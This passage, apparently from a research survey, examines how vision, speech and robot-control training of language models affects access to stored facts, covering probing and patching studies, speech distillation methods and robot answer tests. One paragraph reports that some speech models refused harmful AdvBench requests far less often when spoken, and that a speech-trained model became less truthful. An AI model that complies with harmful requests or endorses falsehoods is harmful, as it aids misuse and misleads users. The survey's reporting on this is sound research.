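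where $H_\ell(t,d)$ is entry $d$ of the part's output vector. The derivative measures how sensitive the prediction is to that entry, and the bracket measures how much the noise changed it. A high score means that restoring the normal output would have a large effect on the prediction, at least to a first approximation.

In all the text models, the important sites were the early layers at the subject's name and the middle-to-late layers at the last token of the prompt. Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-VL used both sites for images too, but the LLaVA models used only the late one. The LLaVA models had answered all of these questions correctly, so the early site cannot be essential for every fact.

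The second method, activation patching, changes the computation directly. For each LLaVA model, Venhoff and colleagues took 100 questions that the text model had answered correctly and the LLaVA model had not. They copied the text model's early MLP outputs for the subject's name into the LLaVA model, at the position where a gradient-based score predicted the greatest benefit. On average, this recovered 35% of the lost answers. Copying the same outputs to a random position recovered 16%.

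The 35% is weaker support for the theory than it seems. The copied outputs came from a model that knew the answer, so they may have contained the answer as well as the subject's identity. Venhoff and colleagues also chose the position that most favoured the text model's answer, and reported the best of several layer ranges. The experiment shows that the later layers of a LLaVA model can use this information when they receive it, but not whether the model's own early layers could still supply it.

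Another comparison, back-patching, comes closer to answering that. It takes the LLaVA model's own image vectors from later layers and inserts them into earlier ones during a second run, so the model can try again to look up the fact. If late recognition were the only obstacle, this should help a good deal. It recovered just 13%, but the early layers may be unable to use vectors in the form that later layers produce. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, the vectors also moved from layers 27–37 only to layers 13–23, which are not very early.

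For the third method, Venhoff and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to identify an image's subject from the vectors at a given layer. They used 2,500 images from 50 everyday categories. In the LLaVA models, the probes did poorly in the early layers and improved sharply from the middle onwards. In Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-VL, they did well at every layer.

### Is late recognition the cause?

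Cohen and colleagues had found a similar delay, but one of their results counts against the simplest explanation, that late recognition causes the loss. When they froze the image vectors at an early layer, so that the language model could not process them further, two versions of LLaVA-MORE could often still name the subject. If the explanation were right, subjects recognised this early should show a smaller gap between recall from names and recall from pictures. Their gap was slightly larger, at 18.2 points against 15.4 for the remaining subjects in one version, and 18.3 against 17.0 in the other.

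Their explanation is that the subject's identity may be present in the image vectors early on but reach the words of the question only in the middle layers. They tested the timing by replacing the image vectors partway through a run with those of another subject. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, when the two subjects were of different types, such as a basketball player and a logo, a replacement at any layer up to 14 made the model name the new subject every time, so the information that determined the answer had evidently not yet left the image positions by that layer.

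The probe results also fit this account. Venhoff and colleagues trained their probes on vectors at the question's tokens, not the image's, so a late rise in accuracy could mean that the model recognizes the subject late or that it transfers the information to those tokens late. In either case, the early MLPs would have no subject to process. Better image vectors would help with late recognition but do little for late transfer.

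The layer at which a model seems to recognize an object also depends on the tool used to measure it. Lee and colleagues attached a vision connector to the frozen GLM-5.2 and tested it on a picture of a dog on grass. The logit lens, a common tool that compares each layer's vectors directly with the model's output vocabulary, detected "dog" only in the middle layers. The Jacobian lens, which accounts for how the remaining layers will change the vectors, detected it by layer 12 of 78. A simple classifier could already separate the dog from the background in the connector's output.

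Telling a dog from grass is far easier than telling one glacier from another, and Venhoff and colleagues used trained probes instead of a logit lens. But they also cite the low similarity between LLaVA's image and word vectors as evidence that early layers cannot use the images. Image and word vectors were just as dissimilar at the input to GLM-5.2, yet the information was present there.

### Reasoning before answering

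If a model still has the facts but struggles to recall them from an image, it should do better when it first writes down what it sees. The subject's name is then ordinary text, which the early layers can process as usual. Venhoff and colleagues tested this by asking the derived models to describe the image, identify the subject and summarise what they knew about it before answering. The text models summarised what they knew about the named subject.

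The text models gained between one and seven points, so some of the benefit comes from reasoning in general. Most derived models gained more. Pixtral-Large rose from 56% to 71%, one point below its text counterpart. LLaVA-1.5-13B rose by nine points while its text model rose by one, which halved the gap. The prompt supplied no new information about the subject, so these models must already have stored many of the facts they had failed to recall.

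With reasoning, LLaVA-1.5-7B's score slipped from 19% to 18%, while the text model's rose from 30% to 35%. Venhoff and colleagues attribute this to poorly structured responses, which is plausible for a small, early model that had to write its reasoning and answer in a strict format. The one-point drop is well within sampling error, so the result shows that reasoning didn't help this model, but not that it did harm. LLaVA-MORE and its backbone each gained five points, so the gap between them stayed at 18 points.

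By contrast, Qwen2.5-VL-7B outscored its backbone, 43% to 35%. Multimodal training may have taught it additional facts, or the pictures may have contained useful clues. Cohen and colleagues noticed such clues in their own data, such as a national team shirt that can reveal which language a player speaks.

### When recognition itself fails

Venhoff and colleagues excluded cases where the model misidentified the subject, but users often meet this error. *Find the Clue, Not the Scene* (Min, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied such cases in four recent models that reason at length before answering: Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma 4 12B, Qwen3.8-27B and Muse Glimmer 30B. An AI judge read the reasoning behind each wrong answer to 1,257 questions about pictured subjects. On average, 76.3% of the errors came from mistaking the subject for something else. The models answered 84.9% of the questions behind these errors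 correctly when told the subject's name. Multiplying the two figures suggests that in roughly 65% of all errors, the model knew the fact but failed to recognise the subject.

Even when a model fails to recognise what an image shows, it may have the relevant knowledge and fail to access it. Min and colleagues studied questions that a model answered correctly in some attempts but not others. They inserted a sentence into the reasoning of a failed attempt, just before the first wrong guess. A distinctive clue, such as the keys that identify Saint Peter in a painting, raised accuracy by 13.3 points, compared with 2.1 points for a general description of the picture. The clues were strong hints, because Min and colleagues kept only those that let another model name the subject without the image. But the models evidently knew what the keys meant and had failed to pick them out.

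*Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues, 2026) reports a less encouraging result for Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 Vision, Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL on 4,863 questions from Cohen and colleagues' collection. Depending on the model, the models failed 9.2–22.7% of the questions because they did not recognise the subject. They answered another 14.4–21.0% correctly only when the question named the subject. The largest group was the 36.8–37.7% that they failed even with the name. For questions about plants and animals, that share was 50.7–63.8%.

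The studies disagree partly because they define recognition differently. Vo and colleagues counted a subject as recognised if the model answered yes to its name and no to three random alternatives of the same type, which is easier than producing the name unaided. They also removed every question that any of the four models could answer without the image, so the remaining questions may involve harder facts. The persistent failures do not demonstrate forgetting, because they did not test the backbone language models, which may never have learned the answers.

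Models with strong general performance still show the gap. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares factual questions about cultural concepts asked in text and through images. It reports drops of about 8 to 28 points when the questions use images, the largest for GPT-5.2, although misrecognition may explain part of the drops.

### Replacing the picture with a caption

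A caption can do the recognising for the model, and so offers another way to test access. Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reasoning*, gave eight open models questions from nine visual benchmarks, either with the image or with a short description that InternVL3-14B had written. They measured the effect as

$$\text{Caption substitution} = \frac{A_{\text{image}} - A_{\text{caption}}}{A_{\text{image}}}$$

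where $A$ is accuracy. Zero means that the caption works as well as the image, and a negative value means that it works better. In roughly a third of the combinations of model and benchmark, the models did at least as well with the caption.

On MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images, InternVL3.5-30B did slightly worse with the images (45.3%) than with no image or caption (about 48%). Its caption substitution of −26.2% implies that it scored about 57% when captions replaced the images. Qwen3-VL-30B showed the expected pattern, scoring 58% with images, about 55% with captions and 46% with neither.

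Fu, Yang and colleagues infer that InternVL3.5 uses knowledge from the backbone's pretraining and that the image interferes with this. Their result is consistent with the model losing access to that knowledge, but the image could also change how the model responds. Lee and colleagues found that their connector could stop a frozen backbone from writing out its reasoning, which could lower scores on MMMU because it tests reasoning as well as knowledge. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations, and it cannot measure forgetting without scores for the original backbones.

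Captions also lose information. In one example, the caption described a partly hidden yellow cube as apparently "cylindrical or rounded", and the model answered that it was a cylinder. A model can therefore do worse with a caption for reasons unrelated to factual recall.

### The same passage as text and as an image

When an image shows a written passage, the model only has to read it, not recognise a face or a building. Even so, many models answer differently when the same words arrive as an image. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) tested seven models on seven benchmarks, using both artificial images of text and realistic documents. It found that light fine-tuning raised accuracy on images to at least the level of typed text. This easy fix suggests that the problem was mostly in reading the input, not in missing knowledge.

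In *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026) tested what happens when such a passage contradicts the answer a model gives without it. They asked the model each question five times with no passage and kept only the questions it answered the same way every time. They then gave the model a passage supporting a different answer, either as text or as an image of that text. They counted the model as following the passage only if it gave the passage's answer in all three attempts.

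Although the wording was identical in both formats, nine of the 13 models followed the image more often than the text on each of the two datasets. Most differences were small, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed images about 53% of the time and text about 21% on one dataset. LLaVA-1.6-7B followed text more often, by 16 points on one dataset and 29 on the other. Following the passage was sometimes the right choice, since the model's own belief could be wrong. The differences therefore show a change in how readily the models agreed with the passage.

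Lee, Yoon and Kim also gave models two passages at once, one as text and one as an image, each supporting a different wrong answer. Many models favoured whichever came last. Reversing the order changed the overall preference of eight models on one dataset and six on the other. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the reversal switched the preferred source in 60% of cases on the first dataset.

Lee, Yoon and Kim changed a model's preference between text and images without changing its weights. They scored this preference from −100, for following only text, to 100, for following only images. LLaVA cuts images into small fixed-size views, whereas Qwen2.5-VL resizes them by a different rule. When the researchers prepared Qwen2.5-VL's images in LLaVA's way, its score fell from 9.7 to −37.2, close to LLaVA's −34.9. Preparing LLaVA's images in Qwen2.5-VL's way raised LLaVA's score only to −30.9, so image preparation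 explains just part of the difference between the two models.

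## Adaptation to speech

A recorded question, like a picture of a written passage, contains words that the backbone could have processed as text. Learning to understand recordings is still difficult, partly because public recordings cover few subjects. Cuervo and colleagues sorted text and speech datasets into 64 subject areas. Educational web pages covered a wide range of these areas, but two of the largest public English speech datasets, LibriHeavy (audiobooks) and Emilia (conversation), were mostly concentrated in a few areas. These recordings therefore provide little training on subjects such as molecular biology.

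Speech also takes far more tokens than text. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Speech-Text Compositional Powers*, estimate that "How are you" takes at most five text tokens but roughly 60 to 200 speech tokens. Large companies can compensate by training on more data. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* describes more than 100 million hours of audio-visual training data, compared with about 142,000 hours for LibriHeavy and the part of Emilia that Cuervo and colleagues used combined.

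### What predicts typed and spoken accuracy

To see what narrow speech data does to a backbone, Cuervo and colleagues, at Apple and the University of Toulon, trained many versions of Qwen2.5-3B. They froze the speech encoder and trained the connector and backbone on sequences that alternated between spoken and written passages. They varied the training objective, the data and the amount of training. The objective was

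$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{distillation}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ordinary}}$$

The ordinary loss trains the model to give a high probability to the next word in the training data. The distillation loss trains it to match all the probabilities the original backbone gives after reading the same content as text. Cuervo and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. They trained on 2 to 12 billion tokens of either the natural recordings or synthetic readings of educational web pages.

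They measured forgetting and misalignment with the two KL formulas given earlier, and accuracy with typed and spoken versions of six multiple-choice tests. Among the models trained on natural recordings, the logarithm of misalignment explained about 75% of the variation in spoken accuracy, and forgetting explained about 74% of the variation in typed accuracy. After controlling for misalignment, forgetting explained only about 5% of the remaining variation in spoken accuracy. Spoken accuracy therefore depended mainly on how similarly the model treated speech and text, and much less on how far its text behaviour had moved from the backbone's.

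These percentages come from 30 data points and a single backbone. They also partly reflect the training objective and the length of training, which affect both the divergences and the scores. With both controlled for, misalignment explained about 34% of the variation in spoken accuracy, and forgetting explained about 23% of the variation in typed accuracy.

With more training on natural recordings, misalignment grew under the ordinary objective but fell when the objective included any distillation. Forgetting rose gradually under every objective, but distillation kept it lower. The practical effect of forgetting was small, since average accuracy on typed input was only slightly lower with ordinary training than with pure distillation. The 74% figure therefore describes variation within a narrow range of scores.

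For the runs with distillation, Cuervo and colleagues modelled misalignment as a function of the number of training tokens, $D$:

$$M = E + B D^{-\beta}$$

The misalignment that would remain however long training continued, $E$, fell from 0.32 at $\alpha = 0.25$ to 0.13 with pure distillation, and to 0.04 when pure distillation used the synthetic web pages. The web pages' wider range of subjects helped mainly in combination with distillation. Ordinary training on them still increased misalignment over time and caused slightly more forgetting than ordinary training on the natural recordings. A narrow range of subjects is therefore not the only cause of forgetting.

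### SALAD

Cuervo and colleagues used these results to design a training method called SALAD. Its first stage distils the backbone on natural recordings for 24 billion tokens. The second stage finds the topics on which the derived model's predictions from speech differ most from the backbone's predictions from text. It then turns text on those topics into synthetic speech, in an amount equal to 1% of the natural speech, and trains for another 1.9 billion tokens.

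After the first stage, spoken accuracy was about 8 points below the backbone's typed accuracy for both the 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter models. The second stage reduced this gap to under 5 points for the smaller model and about 6 for the larger one. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which was trained on far more speech, had a gap of 5 points. Transcribing the speech and giving the text to an unchanged backbone left the smallest gap, 2.2 to 2.5 points.

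Targeting the topics raised the smaller model's score on OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, from 71.9% with randomly chosen topics to 76.7%. The method selected molecular biology most often.

On typed questions, the SALAD models scored 0.5 and 0.9 points above their backbones, while GLM-4-Voice scored 13.6 points below its own. Cuervo and colleagues attribute SALAD's result to distillation, but a third of its training batches were ordinary text, so replay may also have helped. *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side* (2026) reports that Hsiao and colleagues found replay the most effective continual-learning strategy for speech models.

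### Typed and spoken questions in released models

*Cross-Modal Knowledge Distillation for Speech Large Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested released speech models on VoiceBench, a collection of seven tests with typed and spoken versions of each question. The backbone answered only the typed version, while the speech model derived from it answered both. The table shows the overall score and the score on SD-QA, a set of open-ended factual questions.

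| Backbone | Derived model | Overall: backbone, typed | Overall: derived, typed | Overall: derived, spoken | SD-QA: backbone, typed | SD-QA: derived, typed | SD-QA: derived, spoken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | LLaMA-Omni | 81.4 | 74.3 | 37.5 | 76.6 | 57.9 | 39.7 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | Mini-Omni2 | 46.2 | 41.1 | 31.3 | 22.3 | 11.4 | 9.3 |
| Qwen-7B | Qwen2-Audio | 68.3 | 64.5 | 55.4 | 58.2 | 51.2 | 35.7 |
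| Qwen2.5-7B | MiniCPM | 82.8 | 74.8 | 71.0 | 68.5 | 63.1 | 50.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Omni | 82.8 | 78.6 | 75.1 | 68.5 | 61.4 | 58.2 |

On SD-QA, every speech model scored 5 to 19 points below the language model it was built on when questions were typed, and lower still when they were spoken. Multiple-choice exams can miss this loss. LLaMA-Omni, for example, fell by 19 points on typed SD-QA but gained 7 on typed OpenBookQA.

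The SD-QA losses may not all reflect lost facts. LLaMA-Omni's score for following typed instructions also fell, from 76.7 to 51.0, so how it answered had clearly changed. As in the Qwen3 comparisons, the Qwen2.5-7B assistant may not be the exact model that training started from.

Freeze-Omni keeps its backbone frozen, so the stored knowledge was intact. But the model could not make full use of that knowledge from speech. It scored 54.7 on spoken questions, while its backbone scored 79.1 on typed ones.

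### Truthfulness and refusals on spoken questions

Some changes in spoken answers look like a shift in how readily the model agrees or complies. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, LLaMA-Omni scored 98.5 for refusing typed requests but 11.4 for refusing spoken ones. It could therefore still refuse after training, but it seldom refused spoken requests. Mini-Omni2's score fell from 92.9 for typed requests to 57.5 for spoken ones, while the other three models in the table scored above 96 for both.

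Du and colleagues found that truthfulness fell sharply after they trained the chat version of Qwen3-8B on about 30,000 hours of speech. On TruthfulEval, which tests whether answers to spoken questions are truthful and not misleading, the original model scored 71.1 when reading transcripts, and the speech-trained model scored 42.1. Scores on OpenBookQA and MMSU, a broad exam, fell by only about 5 points each. Mishearing is an unlikely explanation, because their design gives the model a transcript along with the speech tokens.

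Truthfulness fell much further than exam accuracy, so the model may have become more likely to endorse false claims. However, a language model graded the answers, and without a typed version of the test, it isn't clear whether the same would have happened in text.

Du and colleagues also tried model merging. They trained the base version of Qwen3-8B on speech, then added the difference between the chat and base weights. This raised the TruthfulEval score to 60.1, still 11 points below the original model's. The merged model apparently had an advantage over the others, because its prompt told it to answer very carefully.

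### Distilling finished speech models

Wang, Li and colleagues also used distillation to repair Qwen2.5-Omni, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the teacher. When they trained the model on about 45,000 spoken questions, using the dataset's own answers lowered the spoken score from 75.1 to 71.3, but using answers written by the teacher raised it to 75.7. Adding about 22,000 typed questions, again with the teacher's answers, raised the spoken score to 77.2 and the typed score from 78.6 to 79.9.

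Distillation closed about a third of the gap to the teacher on typed questions, where the teacher scored 82.8. The model's score on typed SD-QA questions rose from 61.4 to 63.2. The 67,000 general examples seem unlikely to have taught the model many of the facts on that test, so some of the gain probably came from better use of facts it already stored.

A similar method made a newer model worse. In *X-OPD*, Cao, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-Omni, whose developers had described it as on par with its text-only counterpart on text. Across three benchmarks, they measured an average relative drop of 5.5% on typed questions and 11.3% on spoken ones. The typed scores on VoiceBench were almost identical, at 91.0, so the drop on typed questions came from logic problems and long conversations and is weak evidence about factual recall.

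Cao and colleagues then tried to close the gap by further training. Fine-tuning on reference answers increased the typed drop to 17.5%, and fine-tuning on the text model's answers increased it to 15.0%. Their own method, X-OPD, reduced it to 1.0%, and the spoken drop to 3.4%. In X-OPD, the speech model writes its own answers and the text model scores every token. For a spoken question $S$ with transcript $T$, the score for token $y_t$ is

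$$A(y_t) = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid T, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid S, y_{<t})$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that a model gives to the token. A positive score means that the teacher considers the token more likely than the student does, so training makes the student more likely to use it. The method also scores answers to typed questions in the same way. Because the student learns from its own answers, it practises recovering from the errors that it actually makes.

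The two studies disagree about how useful fixed answers from a teacher are. Qwen3-Omni started closer to its text counterpart and had already been through distillation, so training on such answers may have had less room to improve it and more room to harm it. Cao and colleagues also ran the competing methods with settings matched to X-OPD, which may not have suited those methods.

### Which weights speech training disturbs

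Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Textual Capability Degradation in Speech LLMs via Parameter Importance Analysis*, looked for the damage inside the network. They trained speech versions of two Llama models with the LLaMA-Omni recipe, and estimated the importance of each weight $\theta_i$ from how much the loss $L$ would change if the weight were zero:

$$I_i \approx \left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_i}\,\theta_i\right|$$

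They checked the estimate by setting weights to zero and measuring perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between. In the 8-billion-parameter model, removing the most important 3% of weights raised perplexity on text from 3.1 to about 260,000, while removing the least important 3% raised it only to 3.2.

In the 1-billion-parameter model, the weights that mattered most for text were in the later middle layers before speech training and in much earlier layers afterwards. The 8-billion-parameter model mostly kept its pattern, but importance fell in every layer. Wang, Zheng and colleagues conclude that this shift is the main cause of the decline on text. Their evidence is a correlation, and it does not fit the two models well, because the larger one kept its pattern better but lost more accuracy on typed questions.

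They tried two ways to limit the shift. One lowered the learning rate by up to 40% in the layers that mattered most for text, and the other was LoRA. The table shows the 8-billion-parameter model's percentage of correct answers on two sets of factual questions.

| Training | Web Questions, typed | Web Questions, spoken | Llama Questions, typed | Llama Questions, spoken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No speech training | 58.7 | – | 84.7 | – |
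| All weights | 55.7 | 38.7 | 80.0 | 72.0 |
| Layer-wise learning rates | 57.6 | 39.6 | 81.3 | 73.3 |
| LoRA | 56.7 | 42.9 | 81.0 | 75.0 |

Both sets are closed-book tests, and full training lowered accuracy on their typed questions by 3 to 5 points. The same model scored 17 points lower on Web Questions when it heard the questions than when it read them, so misalignment between speech and text was a much larger problem than the loss of typed accuracy. Layer-wise learning rates preserved typed accuracy slightly better, and LoRA gave the best spoken accuracy.

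### Temporary collapse and lasting drift

A single test after training cannot show whether a model lost an ability suddenly or gradually, or whether it had already begun to recover. In *Collapse, Repair, and Drift*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tracked three speech recognition models over 391 training updates on recordings of five Chinese dialects. They trained only the text decoder, at three learning rates, and regularly measured errors on the dialects and on standard Mandarin, which the models could already transcribe.

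At the middle learning rate, $10^{-4}$, errors on both the dialects and Mandarin rose sharply within the first few updates. Qwen3-ASR and FireRed-LLM soon recovered and learned the dialects, but their Mandarin remained somewhat worse than before. MiMo-Audio never properly recovered. All three models failed at $10^{-3}$, while at $10^{-5}$ FireRed-LLM learned the dialects with almost no loss in Mandarin. The training loss changed much less than the number of transcription errors, so the usual training curves showed little sign of these problems.

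Wang, Zhou and colleagues then tested whether the early collapse caused the lasting damage. They restarted training for Qwen3-ASR and FireRed-LLM, at first applying scaled-down copies of the weight changes from the original run. They gradually replaced these with the new run's own updates, and after update 70 training continued normally. Both models avoided the sharp early rise in errors, but their Mandarin still later worsened towards its level in the original run.

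A model can therefore suffer lasting loss without an early collapse, and it can mostly recover from an early collapse. The experiment shows that a test taken during the first few updates can greatly overstate permanent damage, as also happens in vision models. But the experiment measured transcription errors, so it does not show that factual knowledge follows the same course.

### Leaving the original layers untouched

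In *Adapting Text LLMs to Speech via Multimodal Depth Up-Scaling*, Yano, Suzuki and Watanabe (2026) froze the backbone and inserted new layers between its existing ones. Each new layer starts with its output weights at zero, so at first it passes its input through unchanged. Training on 48,000 hours of English speech then adjusts only the new layers and the vectors for speech tokens.

They compared this with full fine-tuning and LoRA on SmolLM2-1.7B, without text replay. The text score is an average over eight benchmarks, and the word error rate measures transcription errors on clean recordings.

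| Method | Text score (%) | Word error rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 69.0 | – |
| Full fine-tuning | 36.5 | 2.3 |
| LoRA | 33.4 | 3.2 |
| New layers throughout the network | 60.8 | 2.4 |
| New layers in the upper half | 66.4 | 2.9 |

Five of the benchmarks generally offer four options and three offer two, so guessing would score about 34%, and both full fine-tuning and LoRA left the model near chance. When Yano and colleagues asked the fully fine-tuned model to translate, simplify and summarise a spoken sentence, it only repeated the word "in". It had evidently stopped working as a general text model, so its score is weak evidence of which facts remained in its weights.

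LoRA did far worse in the study by Yano and colleagues than in the one by Wang, Zheng and colleagues. Yano and colleagues used a rank of 356 rather than 16, which allows much larger changes to the model's behaviour. They also trained only on transcription, whereas Wang, Zheng and colleagues used spoken questions with text answers, which are much closer to the backbone's usual task.

With the new layers removed, SmolLM2 answers typed questions exactly as it did before they were added. It still needs those layers to answer spoken questions, so removing them does not reduce misalignment.

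In *Factorized Delayed Streams Modeling for LLM-Based Streaming ASR*, Takagi, Washizaki and colleagues (2026) show that a model adapted to speech can handle text badly even when its original weights are frozen. They used LoRA to adapt Qwen3.5-0.8B to transcribe speech as it arrives. At each moment, such a model must either write a word or wait. An earlier design adds special timing tokens to the vocabulary, and models adapted this way gave those tokens more than half of the probability even when reading plain text. Takagi and colleagues moved the decision to wait into a separate output, which almost eliminated the problem.

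Even so, perplexity on English text was about 43,000, compared with 59 for the original model. On Japanese text it rose from 440 to about 239,000, close to the roughly 250,000 expected from random guessing across Qwen3.5's vocabulary. During training, the model had always received audio along with text, so text alone was an unfamiliar input. The original weights had not changed, so the rise in perplexity does not mean that training erased the model's knowledge. Removing LoRA and the other additions should restore the original predictions.

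## Adaptation to robot control and image generation

A model trained on images or speech usually still answers in text. Other training teaches a new kind of output, such as robot arm movements in a vision-language-action (VLA) model, or pictures alongside text in a unified model. Forgetting is then harder to measure, because a model trained to move an arm may stop writing usable text even if it retains the knowledge.

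Developers usually build a robot model by further training a vision-language model on demonstrations, which pair camera views and instructions with the correct movements. Researchers therefore compare the robot model with that vision-language model, here called its source model, rather than with the original text backbone. This comparison leaves out anything the backbone lost while learning to process images.

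Tests that require written answers can be misleading for robot models. *TwinBrainVLA* (Yu, Lian and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-VL-4B on robot data alone and tested it on POPE, a set of yes/no questions about whether an object appears in a picture. Its score fell from 88.9% to 0.04%. Guessing would score about 50%, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers. *Bring Back Language to Actions* (Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues, 2026) found a similar collapse in two robot models built from PaliGemma. On VQAv2, a general set of questions about photographs, PaliGemma scored 53.8%, while π0-FAST scored 9.9% and π0.5 8.2%. When asked for captions, π0.5 produced fragments that contained relevant words but no coherent description.

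### Answering by placing a cube

*Does VLA Even Know the Basics?* (Kachaev, Moskalenko and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by having the robot answer with its arm. In its test, Act2Answer, two pictures lie on a simulated table, and the robot must put a cube on the one described in the instruction, such as the picture of sheep or the one with drier grass. The 1,720 questions come from existing vision-language benchmarks and cover 12 categories. Each question runs twice, with the pictures swapped the second time, so a model that always chooses the same side scores 50%.

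Guessing also scores 50%. Most categories have 300 episodes, which gives a 95% margin of error of about 5.7 points. Kachaev and colleagues therefore treat a score above 55.7% as evidence of usable knowledge. The celebrity category has only 140 episodes, so its margin is 8.3 points.

The study covered seven robot models and nine vision-language models. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the six robot models with scores in every category and for Prismatic-7B, the source model of OpenVLA. Prismatic-7B answered in text, indicating whether the named picture was visible and on which side.

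| Category | Prismatic-7B (text) | OpenVLA | SpatialVLA | π0 | InternVLA-M1 | Xiaomi-Robotics-R0 | Magma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 96 | 89 | 87 | 86 | 90 | 91 | 89 |
| Shape | 85 | 64 | 83 | 49 | 66 | 82 | 81 |
| Emotion | 82 | 48 | 47 | 51 | 53 | 63 | 72 |
| Attribute | 59 | 51 | 48 | 50 | 49 | 52 | 63 |
| State | 61 | 49 | 50 | 48 | 53 | 50 | 59 |
| Symmetry | 67 | 45 | 45 | 46 | 43 | 58 | 37 |
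| Counting | 52 | 48 | 52 | 50 | 48 | 48 | 51 |
| Clock time | 96 | 49 | 46 | 48 | 49 | 52 | 77 |
| Public signs | 75 | 49 | 51 | 46 | 54 | 64 | 88 |
| Traffic signs | 76 | 46 | 57 | 48 | 53 | 57 | 80 |
| Celebrities | 99 | 50 | 55 | 38 | 52 | 68 | 94 |
| Living things | 82 | 52 | 49 | 45 | 58 | 56 | 77 |

All six robot models did well on colour, and all but π0 beat chance on shape. In the other categories, most scores were close to 50%. OpenVLA's source model recognised celebrities 99% of the time and read clocks correctly 96% of the time, while OpenVLA scored at chance on both. Magma, however, beat chance in every category except symmetry and counting. Skill at handling objects doesn't reliably predict these scores. The project page for *Does VLA Even Know the Basics?* lists π0 at 94% on LIBERO, a standard set of manipulation tasks.

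The comparison with source models has weaknesses. PaliGemma, from which π0 was built, scored between 47% and 53% in every category, so the test cannot show that π0 lost anything. PaliGemma scored 47% on colour, where π0 scored 86%, which suggests that PaliGemma could not handle the question format. Wording also affects scores. When Kachaev and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B, another vision-language model, a "put cube on" instruction like the robots', its score on emotions fell from 86% to 55%. Most of the vision-language models' scores fell much less, so wording probably explains only part of the gap between the robot models and their source models.

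Most of the questions also test whether a model can match a word to a picture, so the results are weak evidence of whether it can recall a date or a birthplace.

### Lost knowledge or poor control?

A robot may put the cube in the wrong place because it doesn't know the answer or because it can't move the cube accurately. Kachaev and colleagues make poor control less likely by requiring the same short, simple movement in every episode. On the colour questions, OpenVLA put the cube on the right colour in 89% of episodes, so poor control can hardly explain why it chose the right celebrity only half the time.

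The score separates the two less well, because a cube that lands on neither picture counts as a wrong answer. A model that misses both pictures in 20% of episodes and chooses correctly in 60% of the rest would score 48%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Misses could also explain scores well below 50%, such as π0's 38% on celebrities, since a model that had only lost the knowledge would still guess right half the time. The arrangement of the pictures can also affect the score. SpatialVLA scored 90% on symmetry in one arrangement and 0% with the pictures swapped, so it was choosing a side regardless of what they showed.

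A third possibility is that the model has the relevant information but doesn't use it to choose a movement. To test this, Kachaev and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the vectors at each layer to predict the correct side, using questions about attributes, states, emotions and counting. In OpenVLA's vision-language layers, the best classifiers averaged 69%, although the robot's choices in these categories were at chance. In π0, the best accuracy fell from 65% in the vision-language layers to 55% in the layers that generate movements. The models therefore contained some useful information that didn't guide the arm's movements. But the classifiers learned from the correct answers, so they may have picked up visual differences, such as a smile, that the model never connected with the instruction.

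Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RoboSemanticBench*, separate control from choice more directly. Their robots receive a multiple-choice question about arithmetic or general knowledge and must pick up the block that stands for the right answer. If a robot picks up any block in a fraction $G$ of episodes and the right block in a fraction $T$, its score with $N$ options is

$$\frac{T/G - 1/N}{1 - 1/N}$$

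This score is 0 for guessing and 1 for always choosing correctly, however often the robot fails to pick up a block. After fine-tuning on demonstrations of the task, π0 picked up a block in 98.4% of episodes but the right one in only 12.7%. π0.5 picked up a block in 99.7% and the right one in 21.8%. Half the tests had four options and half had ten, so a robot that always picked up a random block would get the right one 17.5% of the time on average. π0.5's average score was only 0.05.

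One model in the study wrote out its reasoning before moving the robot arm. In about 90% of the arithmetic episodes where it picked up a block but failed the task, it had reasoned its way to the right answer but still took the wrong block. But the model had practised such reasoning during robot training, so its correct answers do not show how much of the source model's knowledge survived.

### Does training on visual questions help?

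Kachaev and colleagues found that robot models did better if their developers had kept training them on vision-language data alongside robot data. The three models trained this way, Magma, Xiaomi-Robotics-R0 and InternVLA-M1, average 63% across the 12 categories, compared with 53% for the other three. Most of this advantage comes from Magma and Xiaomi-Robotics-R0. InternVLA-M1 averages 56%, the same as SpatialVLA, which was trained mostly on robot data. The models also differ in their source models and architecture, so the comparison cannot show that the vision-language data caused the difference.

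More controlled tests are less encouraging. When Yu, Zhang and colleagues added visual questions to one model's robot training, the model picked the right block in 8.2% of episodes, down from 10.7%. Yu, Lian and colleagues mixed equal amounts of robot data and general visual questions, and scores on typed answers still fell steeply.

Further training on robot tasks can lower the scores again. After supervised fine-tuning on a small set of pick-and-place demonstrations, OpenVLA scored lower in 11 of the 12 Act2Answer categories, and its average fell from 53% to 47%. Many of these scores were below 50%, so the extra training probably also made the robot miss the pictures or misread instructions more often.

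A model can score poorly on a task after further training and still retain the underlying ability. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) describes training π0 and GR00T on ten manipulation tasks, one after another. On one set of tasks, success on earlier tasks later fell by an average of 70 points for π0 and 75 for GR00T. It hardly fell when training also included stored demonstrations of the earlier tasks, and a few steps of fine-tuning could restore skills that seemed lost. These were manipulation skills, so the result may not apply to world knowledge.

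### Image generation: one run at a time

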